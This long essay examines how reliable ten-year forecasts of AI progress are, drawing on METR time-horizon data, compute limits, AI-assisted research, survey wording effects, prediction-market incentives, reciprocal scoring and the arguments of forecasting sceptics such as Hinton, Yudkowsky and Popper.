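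OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over.

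METR's November update added some tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers train models largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, and work like choosing a research direction is much harder to check that way. Many remote jobs include both kinds of work.

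The tests are also running out of tasks that models fail, which METR needs to find a model's limit. In January, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, but the rest of its title warns that measurement is becoming more difficult, so the problem seems to remain.

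An error in the measured time horizons distorts long-range forecast dates less than an error in their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for doubtful human completion times. It found that a systematic error could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which is 1.2 doublings and would shift forecast dates by about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% error in the growth rate shifts a two-year forecast by about ten weeks and a ten-year forecast by about a year. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

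### Limits on money, chips and power

The formula assumes that next year's growth is drawn from the same process as last year's, but that process can change. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found such a change in three of the four measures of AI ability it examined, at about the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Progress on the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems with few attempts and no outside tools, followed one straight line throughout. Farmer and Lafond's records contain some breaks like this, so their error estimates include the errors that such breaks usually cause. But those records cover the prices of products such as polystyrene, which may be a poor guide to AI.

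AI progress may slow partly because developers have relied on a supply of computing power that can't keep growing at its recent rate. They used to train each new generation of model with about 100 times as much computation as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports the view of Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, that a hundredfold increase every two years would need ten times more capacity each year, which he called unrealistic. The same increase every three years would need about five times more each year, which he thought might be feasible.

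Even fivefold yearly growth in computing power soon becomes very hard to sustain. The largest AI sites planned for 2026 draw about one gigawatt. After four years of fivefold growth, a site would have 625 times the computing power. If chips did four times as much work per watt by then, the site would still need about 156 gigawatts, roughly a third of the average electricity use of the United States. No company will build that by 2030, so growth in computing power has to slow around then, and builders may run short of chips or money before power.

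It is less clear how much AI progress would slow as a result. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pretraining computation than its predecessor because its researchers had found more efficient ways to improve a model. If the growth rate of the time horizon halves from the start of 2031, a forecast for 2028 does not change, but a forecast for 2036 loses 9 of its 30 doublings, and the last date in the table moves from mid-2035 to early 2040.

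### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress could also speed up, because AI now does some of the work of improving AI. Sarma and colleagues call the extent of AI's contribution the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. The technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, such as polystyrene, contributed little to their own improvement.

The most detailed evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, which the AI 2027 team used for its latest revision. METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data. It found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of it to AI, though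 Anthropic's researchers were still in charge and mainly used the models as assistants.

There are good reasons not to rely on this too heavily. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's own: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Staff told METR that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs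 appear to explain much of the acceleration.

In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and Claude could lead work without speeding it up.

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress by the loss, which falls as predictions improve. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its recent models. METR calculated in November that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025.

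Seven is striking partly because earlier progress was so slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI was improving its models during those years in other ways that the loss doesn't reflect. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI attributes the recent fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. But it thinks AI could produce a sudden run of pretraining advances as early as 2027, as AI has in mathematics.

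Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the company's progress. Its index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When one new model scored above the trend, the company credited more computing power and organisational effort. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been talking about newer work than the report covered. It is also possible that AI contributes a lot to each advance without making advances come faster, for example because each one is harder to find than the last.

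Other measurements show smaller effects than METR found at Anthropic. On OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. In July, The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* described a test in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 a run to make a small language model train faster. The best two achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Human volunteers at the time were spending roughly $2,500 of effort on each 1%. Those models are now out of date, and the volunteers had already made the training very fast.

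Forecasters who follow AI closely did not expect the recent acceleration. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The post adds that, judging by public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once in 2026 and then continued at its old rate. The case for a lasting change in the rate depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

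### Why a small change matters more after ten years

A one-time jump, a faster steady rate and a rate that keeps rising look much the same after a year but lead to very different forecasts for 2036. Two of Todd's forecasts for the end of 2026 were much too low, partly because he wasn't sure that a faster trend would last. The same mistake would cause a much larger error in a ten-year forecast.

The table starts from the steady rate of three doublings a year and changes that rate by 10% each year. In the faster column, the time horizon doubles 3 times in the first year, 3.3 times in the second and about 7 times in the tenth. A 10% annual change is small compared with the near-doubling of speed that METR reported at Anthropic in a single year.

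| Years ahead | Steady rate | 10% faster each year | 10% slower each year | Spread from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 doublings | 6.3 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 15 | 18.3 | 12.3 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 30 | 47.8 | 19.5 | 5.9 |

At two years, the change adds or removes 0.3 doublings, much less than the ordinary scatter. At five years, its effect is about as large as the scatter. At ten years, it adds 18 doublings or removes 10, which is two or three times the scatter. The formula's range is therefore a minimum for a forecast this long, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the trend will bend, and past scatter is no guide to that.

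For the funder, the effect depends on how much AI still has to improve before it can do most remote work. If a time horizon of one working year is enough, the 10% allowance moves the date by only about a month in either direction, so AI that can do this work arrives in 2028 with faster or slower progress. If the required time horizon is a million times longer, the date moves from mid-2035 to mid-2033 with faster progress and to early 2045 with slower progress. The 2033 date is well within her programme, and the 2045 date is more than eight years after it ends. If the rate falls by 10% a year, each year adds fewer doublings than the last, and the time horizon never doubles more than 30 times in total. An expert who expects this kind of slowdown and thinks the job needs more doublings than that should assign some probability to AI never being able to do it.

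## Whether a ten-year forecast can be checked or rewarded

Suppose the funder's expert adopts the invented table as his own and gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most remote work by the end of 2036. Before trusting that figure, the funder can ask whether people in 2036 will still agree on what the question means, whether anyone will learn from the result in time to forecast better, and whether the expert gains anything by being right. A ten-year forecast about AI has trouble with all three tests, while a forecast of next month's oil price passes them easily.

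### Will the question keep its meaning?

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI, which covers every task, and others about full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time, but the median dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. The gap was just as odd in the first survey, seven years earlier, for which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports waits of 45 years for HLMI and 122 for full automation.

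Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates for HLMI and full automation differ so much. Only people who got the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about full automation had first estimated dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may also have estimated when employers would use the machines, although they were told to ignore that.

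This comparison can't isolate the effect of wording because several things differed at once. The researchers also tested wording more cleanly, in a randomized experiment. They asked a random half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach each of three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). They asked the other half for the probability that the same event would happen within each of three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Respondents who supplied years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. The survey's 2047 comes from giving the two versions equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such changes usually move forecasts by 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the gap here.

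The funder can run a small version of this experiment by asking her expert for the year by which he thinks the chance reaches 50%, then asking a week later for the chance by the end of 2036. If he answers 2033 and then 35%, he has contradicted himself, and she should treat neither number as his considered view.

A forecasting question can also lose its meaning after people have answered it. In 2026, for example, researchers disagreed about whether AGI already existed. In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that today's systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims depend on redefining AGI, which originally meant flexible competence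 in unfamiliar situations rather than high scores on set tests.

Company leaders added to the confusion. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said earlier in the year that AI had reached AGI, meaning an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said such agents had no chance of building a company like Nvidia. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the AGI era, and Huang declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test this time, and no generally accepted test exists.

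Some researchers would put the date years earlier. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do many things their developers hadn't trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, thinks it hasn't arrived, since a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet.

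While AGI was far off, forecasters had little need to choose between these definitions, because they could imagine one machine that met them all. Real systems meet some definitions and fail others. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first general one. That gap of about three years matters far more to someone planning for 2028 than it would have to someone forecasting in 1990.

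OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used to contain terms that depended on AGI, so both companies had a commercial interest in how it was defined. They have since replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed period, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally announcing AGI, he said that the word no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a guiding idea.

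Naming a judge doesn't fully solve the problem. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* describes a betting contract that pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created AGI. Brockman said of AGI in September, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Traders could dispute whether a personal opinion counts as an announcement, and in any case the contract is a bet on what a company will choose to say. Much simpler words can also cause disputes. Adams (2026), in *It's Not On The House*, describes one over about $57 million of trading on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the Super Bowl, where she appeared briefly in the background without a microphone.

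A forecast about "most remote work" may be hard to check because the work may change, even though the term sounds safer than "AGI". Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, says that businesses often automate by offering something different. A restaurant owner might design a new menu around what machines can cook, and portable music players gave people another way to listen to music without automating concert halls. By 2036 employers may have reorganised office work so much that nobody can say what share of the 2026 jobs AI could do. The funder could fix a list of today's tasks and have someone test AI on it in 2036, though some of those tasks might no longer matter. Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions, which is more robust but takes more work and makes forecasting duller.

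### Will anyone learn from the result?

Forecasters improve by predicting, checking and adjusting. Sempere objects that long questions allow very few of these cycles. A forecaster who waits for each result before changing his method would need 30 years to change it three times using ten-year questions, but only three months using one-month questions.

The expert may have learned on short-term questions instead, and Sempere worries that some habits learned that way are wrong for long-term ones. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for forecasting the next month but possibly terrible for the next decade. A forecaster may not know that he has picked up the habit.

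Rare events can also make a track record misleading, as they could have with Tetlock's nuclear experts. In Sempere's example, a disaster has a 2% chance each year. A forecaster who always says zero will probably have a better score after ten years than one who correctly says 2%, because there is an 82% chance that the disaster won't have happened. A funder who chose between them by track record would then choose the one who had ignored the risk.

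The best direct evidence on whether short-range forecasting skill carries over to long-range forecasts comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasters' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter did not consistently lean towards either higher or lower risk.

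This shows that a short-range record couldn't settle these forecasters' long-range disagreements. Short-range skill may still help at long range, since nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules on the short-range questions, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, though the group's median was considerably more accurate than its typical member. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, and will provide the first good evidence on whether the people who did well over three years also did well over eight.

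Until then, the forecast the funder gets depends heavily on which skilled forecasters it asks. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, also has a strong record, but it expected much more change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did.

A forecast can also change the outcome it concerns. If a government restricts AI in offices because of the expert's 60% forecast, and AI then doesn't take over remote work, his forecast will look worse because the government acted on it. He could have forecast what would happen without restrictions, but no one could check that forecast once the restrictions were in place.

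For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked a panel of experts which research questions about AI forecasting mattered most. The top priorities included how to validate forecasts that hadn't fully come due. Six years later, Sarma and colleagues still list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Will being right pay?

Prediction markets are supposed to reward accuracy with money. A contract might pay $1 at the end of 2036 if AI can do most remote work by then, and nothing otherwise. An expert who believes the chance is 60% expects the contract to pay 60 cents on average, so if it costs 50 cents, he expects to make 20%.

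Suppose an expert can buy a contract for 50 cents that pays $1 in ten years if an event happens, and he puts the chance at 60%. His expected return is 20%, which would be excellent over one year but comes to about 1.8% a year over ten. A safe bond paying 4% a year would turn the same 50 cents into 74. He would do better to buy the bond, even though he is convinced that the market is wrong by ten percentage points.

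The bond would grow by a factor of 1.48 over ten years, so he would buy the contract only if it cost less than 60 cents divided by 1.48, or about 41 cents. The same calculation applies to a bet against the event, which he thinks has a 40% chance of paying. The table shows the prices at which someone who thinks the event has a 60% chance of happening would bet, if the alternative is a 4% bond.

| Years until the contract pays | Bets on the event below | Bets against it above |
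|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 cents | 62 cents |
| 5 | 49 cents | 67 cents |
| 10 | 41 cents | 73 cents |
| 20 | 27 cents | 82 cents |

A trader has a reason to correct almost any mistake in the price of a contract that pays out in one year, but if it pays out in ten, he wouldn't trade at any price from 41 to 73 cents. The funder therefore can't treat a price of 50 cents for 2036 as a 50% forecast, even if the traders are well informed.

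The trader might not have to wait ten years. If other traders come to agree with him next year, he can sell at 60 cents and take his 20% gain early. But then he is betting on when other people will change their minds, and he could be wrong about that even if he is right about AI. An exchange could fix most of the problem of tying up his money by paying interest on it.

Bets on AI have their own problem, which interest wouldn't fix. Sempere points out that someone who bets on "unimaginable wealth" wins his money when he needs it least, so he has an incentive to bet against it. The bias could also run the other way. A remote worker who fears losing her job might overpay for a contract that pays out if she does, as people do for insurance. In both cases the price reflects how much a dollar would be worth in that future as well as how likely that future is.

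Traders prefer quicker bets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported in January 2026 that sport made up 81% of monthly trading on Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets. It contrasted this with important foreign policy questions that were slow, conditional or hard to settle. Forecasters who work for reputation rather than profit have weak incentives too. Sempere describes forecasting as mostly a badly paid hobby that people leave as their careers advance. A forecaster may therefore have quit long before anyone checks the forecast in 2036.

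### Paying people to predict other forecasters

An organiser who can't wait ten years for the true answer can score people against other skilled forecasters, as *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes. The organiser divides people with good records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person forecasts the event and earns more the closer his forecast is to the other team's median. If he thinks the other team is capable and trying to be right, his best guess about their answer is also his best guess about the truth.

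The method's weak point is its assumption that forecasters will make an effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people competing for a prize by trying to match one another's estimates of deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three would win by saying zero, or by repeating a figure from a quick search, as long as they all did the same. They argue that including one person known to work hard would prevent this, because the others could then match her only by doing the work themselves.

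In a June 2021 test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 people answered ten questions on topics such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases at the end of that month. One group was told it would be scored against the outcomes, another that it would be scored against a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third that prizes would be random. The two scored groups had almost the same median accuracy, and both beat the unscored one. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes. The experiment is good evidence that the method works for forecasts about four weeks ahead.

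A second study shows how paying forecasters for agreement can fail. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how far various policies would reduce the number. The teams ranked the policies in a very similar order without speaking to each other. Their combined forecast was about 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. The actual toll was nearly 379,000 in 2020 and about 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Because the bonuses rewarded agreement, forecasters could earn them even when both teams made the same error.

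Afterwards, 7 of the 19 people who completed a survey said that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. The differences were small, but they might be larger for questions about AI. A forecaster in the 2022 tournament who privately gave AI a 50% chance of winning mathematical olympiad gold by 2025 would have lost money by saying so if the organisers had paid only for matching the superforecasters' 2.3%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people best at predicting others' views in that tournament gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk. This might be because they were wiser, or just because their own views were closer to the crowd's.

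Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, still think the method could save many lives, but they concede that its benefits may be "confined to a 1-to-5 year planning horizon". The funder can reasonably use it to make a panel work harder on a forecast for 2036, but she can't use it to find out whether the panel is right.

### Scoring milestones along the way

An organiser can instead break a long forecast into steps and score the early ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting possible steps towards extinction, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange, as well as for persuading others and guessing their answers.

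The funder could ask her expert to name a milestone for 2028, such as AI running a company's payroll for six months without help. Suppose he says his 60% for 2036 would rise to 80% if that happened and fall to 45% if it didn't. Those figures are consistent only if he gives the milestone a 43% chance, because 43% of 80 plus 57% of 45 is about 60. At the end of 2028 she can score the 43% and will know whether to raise or lower the 60%.

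But events in 2028 won't test the 80% or the 45%. Those numbers depend on how much the forecaster thinks the milestone matters, and forecasters have often been wrong about that. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that in 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a machine would pass the world champion in 1997. But anyone who had treated chess as a major step towards machines doing every job would have drawn the wrong conclusion when the forecast came true.

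Newer tests have the same weakness. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently AI learns in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 99.9% when the software running the test preserved the model's reasoning between steps, and 62.7% on the standard set-up. A forecast of at least 90% would therefore have been right or wrong depending on which set-up was used. ARC Prize, which runs the test, also warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

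The survey milestones that AI reached early were still informative because they showed that researchers had underestimated the speed of progress. Milestones seem most useful for checking forecasts of speed, and the funder should choose ones close to the work her trainees will do.

### Testing AI forecasters on the past

AI systems now forecast short-range events about as well as the best people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a seasonal tournament in 2026 in which people took the first two places and an AI came third. Developers can also train an AI only on data from before a certain date, ask it about the years that followed, and mark its answers the same day, which they can't do with a person. In principle, that would supply the feedback that long-range forecasters lack.

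So far the evidence on AI forecasting skill comes mostly from short-range questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the resolved questions on ForecastBench, a leading test of AI forecasters, are mainly short-range ones with plenty of data, while the longer ones are still open. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the dates are easy to check. Some of the apparent skill may also come from copying market prices. *The copier line* mentions a model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

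On long-range questions, people have mainly compared forecasters with each other. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the chance that colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may share assumptions, as the COVID-19 teams did.

A ten-year test on past data would need questions about 2026 and a model trained only on text written by the end of 2016. Keeping later knowledge out is hard. An article from 2015 may have been corrected in 2020, and the person who writes the questions knows which technologies turned out to be important. Farmer and Lafond avoided most of this problem when they tested their formula on old cost records, because the formula uses five numbers, and later answers can't leak into those as they can into a language model's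 training text.

Even a clean test would cover few separate decades. The earlier the developers set the cutoff for training text, the less text they have, and the less the model resembles the one the funder would use. They could ask it thousands of questions about 2026, but many of the answers would depend on the same few events, such as the pandemic and the success of large language models. Getting those right would be impressive, but it would be evidence from only one decade.

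## Deciding whether to decline: the reasons given and the replies

Nobody can score a forecast for 2036 until 2036, so the funder may begin to sympathise with her third expert, who would not give a date. Some famous AI researchers seem to agree with him, but most of them decline to predict something narrower than a date for AI, and several have published forecasts that extend well past the point where they say prediction fails.

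### What the sceptics decline to predict

Geoffrey Hinton states the objection to long-range forecasts most strongly. On Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology Podcast in June 2026, he compared predicting the future to looking into fog. He said people can see clearly for a year or two, but beyond that "you have no idea". CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting* also quotes him saying that "whatever happens 10 years in the future is something we can't predict now". Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* includes a fuller version of this remark, in which he gives as his reason that AI may be growing exponentially.

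Hinton explained his comparison with driving in fog to personnel chiefs in late 2024, in a talk transcribed in Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*. On a clear night, the tail lights of the car in front dim with the square of the distance, so they are a ninth as bright at three times the distance. But fog removes a fixed fraction of the light with every yard, so a driver who can see well at 100 yards sees nothing at 200, despite expecting to see something.

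Suppose the fog halves the light every 10 yards. About a thousandth of it remains after 100 yards and a millionth after 200. The light fades gradually, with no wall at any distance, until it is too faint for the driver to see. A lamp a thousand times brighter would stay visible for about another 100 yards. By Hinton's own analogy, then, how far ahead people can forecast should depend on what they are forecasting. The world's population in 2036 should be much easier to forecast than the most popular AI product of that year.

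Hinton readily makes forecasts within the range he considers clear. In December 2025 he told CNN that the length of task AI can do doubles about every seven months, and that in a few years it would handle software projects that take a person a month (Fortune, 2025). METR's latest figures would put month-long tasks within AI's reach in mid-2027, so even his short-range forecast probably understated the pace.

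He also forecasts beyond it. In the 2024 talk about fog, he said he was very confident that in perhaps ten years AI would read almost all medical scans, with a doctor checking. In a 2018 interview with Ford in *Architects of Intelligence*, he thought it reasonably probable that AI would converse as well as a person for two hours within 10 to 100 years, and very unlikely that it would do so before the end of the next decade. In May 2023 he said AI might overtake people in 5 to 20 years. By April 2025 his range for superintelligence was 4 to 19 years, according to PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*, and Fortune reports that he thought AGI could arrive in ten years or less. The 2023 and 2025 ranges cover almost the same years, 2028 to 2043 and 2029 to 2044. His estimate of when AI will surpass people seems fairly stable, even though he seems to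 have no idea what AI will be like in ten years. The page for the 2026 podcast, Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, lists as a topic why he thinks superintelligence may come sooner than many expect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, declines to give confident dates. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) writes that people can rarely predict the timing of a big development with confidence "beyond a one- or two-year horizon", though they can sometimes say useful things about its consequences. He and Nate Soares take the same position in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it is an easy call that superhuman AI would be lethal, but a hard call when it will be developed.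 They write that it may take another ten years, or a breakthrough may come tomorrow. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing on which move.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a different kind of forecast, the probability of human extinction from AI. They reject such forecasts as a basis for public policy but don't object to them in research or private decisions. They also make a long-range forecast themselves, though without odds. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades", and Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes the same forecast from the paper behind the slides.

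Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, is wary of predicting dates but has said that superhuman AI will probably arrive in his children's lifetime.

None of these people sets the limit of forecasting at five years. Hinton and Yudkowsky set it at one or two, and Yudkowsky and Soares won't name a date at any distance. They also disagree about which part of the future is hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares are sure of the outcome but unsure of the date, while Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly sure of the pace but think nobody can put a usable probability on extinction. The third expert therefore can't rely on their authority as a group, so his case depends on the reasons he gives.

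### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the most general reason in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who could would already know it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. If AI that does most remote work depends on an idea no one has had yet, no one can describe that idea today, and perhaps no one can predict when someone will have it.

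Forecasters have nonetheless predicted the effects of inventions they could not describe. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years, from about 60 to 65,000. Engineers managed about nine of the ten doublings, mostly with techniques he had not known about. Many separate inventions raised the same number, so he did not need to foresee any one of them. Popper allowed for something like this, since he wrote that his argument did not rule out every kind of social prediction.

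A trend helps forecast an event only if it leads to that event. Sarma and colleagues consider whether current methods will lead to AGI arguably the central disagreement in AI forecasting. People who think gradual improvements to current methods will be enough tend to expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. People who think deep learning will reach a fundamental limit tend to say the 2050s or later. Popper's argument has little force against the first group but a good deal against the second, whose forecasts depend on a new idea that can't be extrapolated from a trend.

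It can be hard to tell whether progress depends on a missing discovery or on a steady trend. Hinton recalls that his neural networks in the 1980s learned less than he had hoped, and that they turned out to have mainly lacked scale. If he had said then that a network a million times bigger would work, it would have sounded like "a pathetic excuse". The problem looked like a missing discovery but was largely a shortage of computing power, which was growing steadily.

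Yudkowsky applies the argument to the people closest to a discovery. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he did it himself. Yudkowsky argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same two years before the invention as fifty years before, so the feeling is little help in predicting the date. Most experts are in a worse position than Fermi was, because progress depends on whoever knows the most, and they don't know what that person knows.

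The Wright story is somewhat unreliable. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the estimate as a thousand years instead of fifty, and either figure was the remark of a dejected man, not a considered forecast. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave a better reply. Suppose someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the roll that ends the game, so a correct forecast can look foolish when the 1 comes up. Similarly, if flight had a 2% chance of succeeding in any given year, the average wait was fifty years, but the chance of success within two years was still about 4%. On this view, keeping the same estimate was no mistake, and Wright would have been wrong only to feel sure of it.

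Yudkowsky guesses that the best forecasters of the time would have said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" throughout. That would be a usable forecast if it came with odds. His examples are a reason for the third expert not to name a single year with confidence, but they don't justify withholding a probability distribution over many years.

The same essay contains a test for experts who are confident that AI is far off. At a conference where several well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very distant, Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, the panel hesitantly gave two answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that test whether the reader can work out what a pronoun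 refers to. AI was then scoring 50% to 60%, and a new method reached about 70% within months. Models reached 90% in 2019, so the second answer was at best narrowly right.

Yudkowsky concludes that people who can't say what is impossible in two years shouldn't be confident about ten. This argument works well against an expert who tells the funder that remote work is safe until 2040, but it has little effect on one who gives AI a 60% chance by the end of 2036, because he hasn't said that anything is impossible.

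### What happens after superhuman AI

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people will be unable to foresee events once machines are more intelligent than humans. To predict what such machines will do, a forecaster would need to think of everything they might think of. People sometimes give this as a reason not to discuss AI timelines at all.

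Vinge himself forecast when superhuman intelligence would arrive, writing that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His argument limits forecasts of what happens after it arrives, but gives no reason against forecasting when it will arrive.

The distinction matters to the funder because she wants to know both when AI will be able to do most remote work and what her trainees could earn in 2036. The second answer depends partly on what happens after such AI arrives. The invented table gives a 42% chance that it arrives by the end of 2031, in which case the forecaster would have five years of change to describe. Such AI need not be superhuman, but its effects could still be hard to foresee. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the examples of cars and social media, whose effects on society came from how people and technology interacted and could not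 be predicted from the technology alone. An expert can answer her first question and decline the second without being inconsistent.

### Evidence too thin for a single number

Even if a forecast is possible in principle, the evidence may be too weak to support a figure like 60%. Narayanan and Kapoor set out three ways to justify a probability. One is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory, or to combine theory with observation, as astronomers do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a huge one occurs. A forecaster who can do neither has to rely on judgement.

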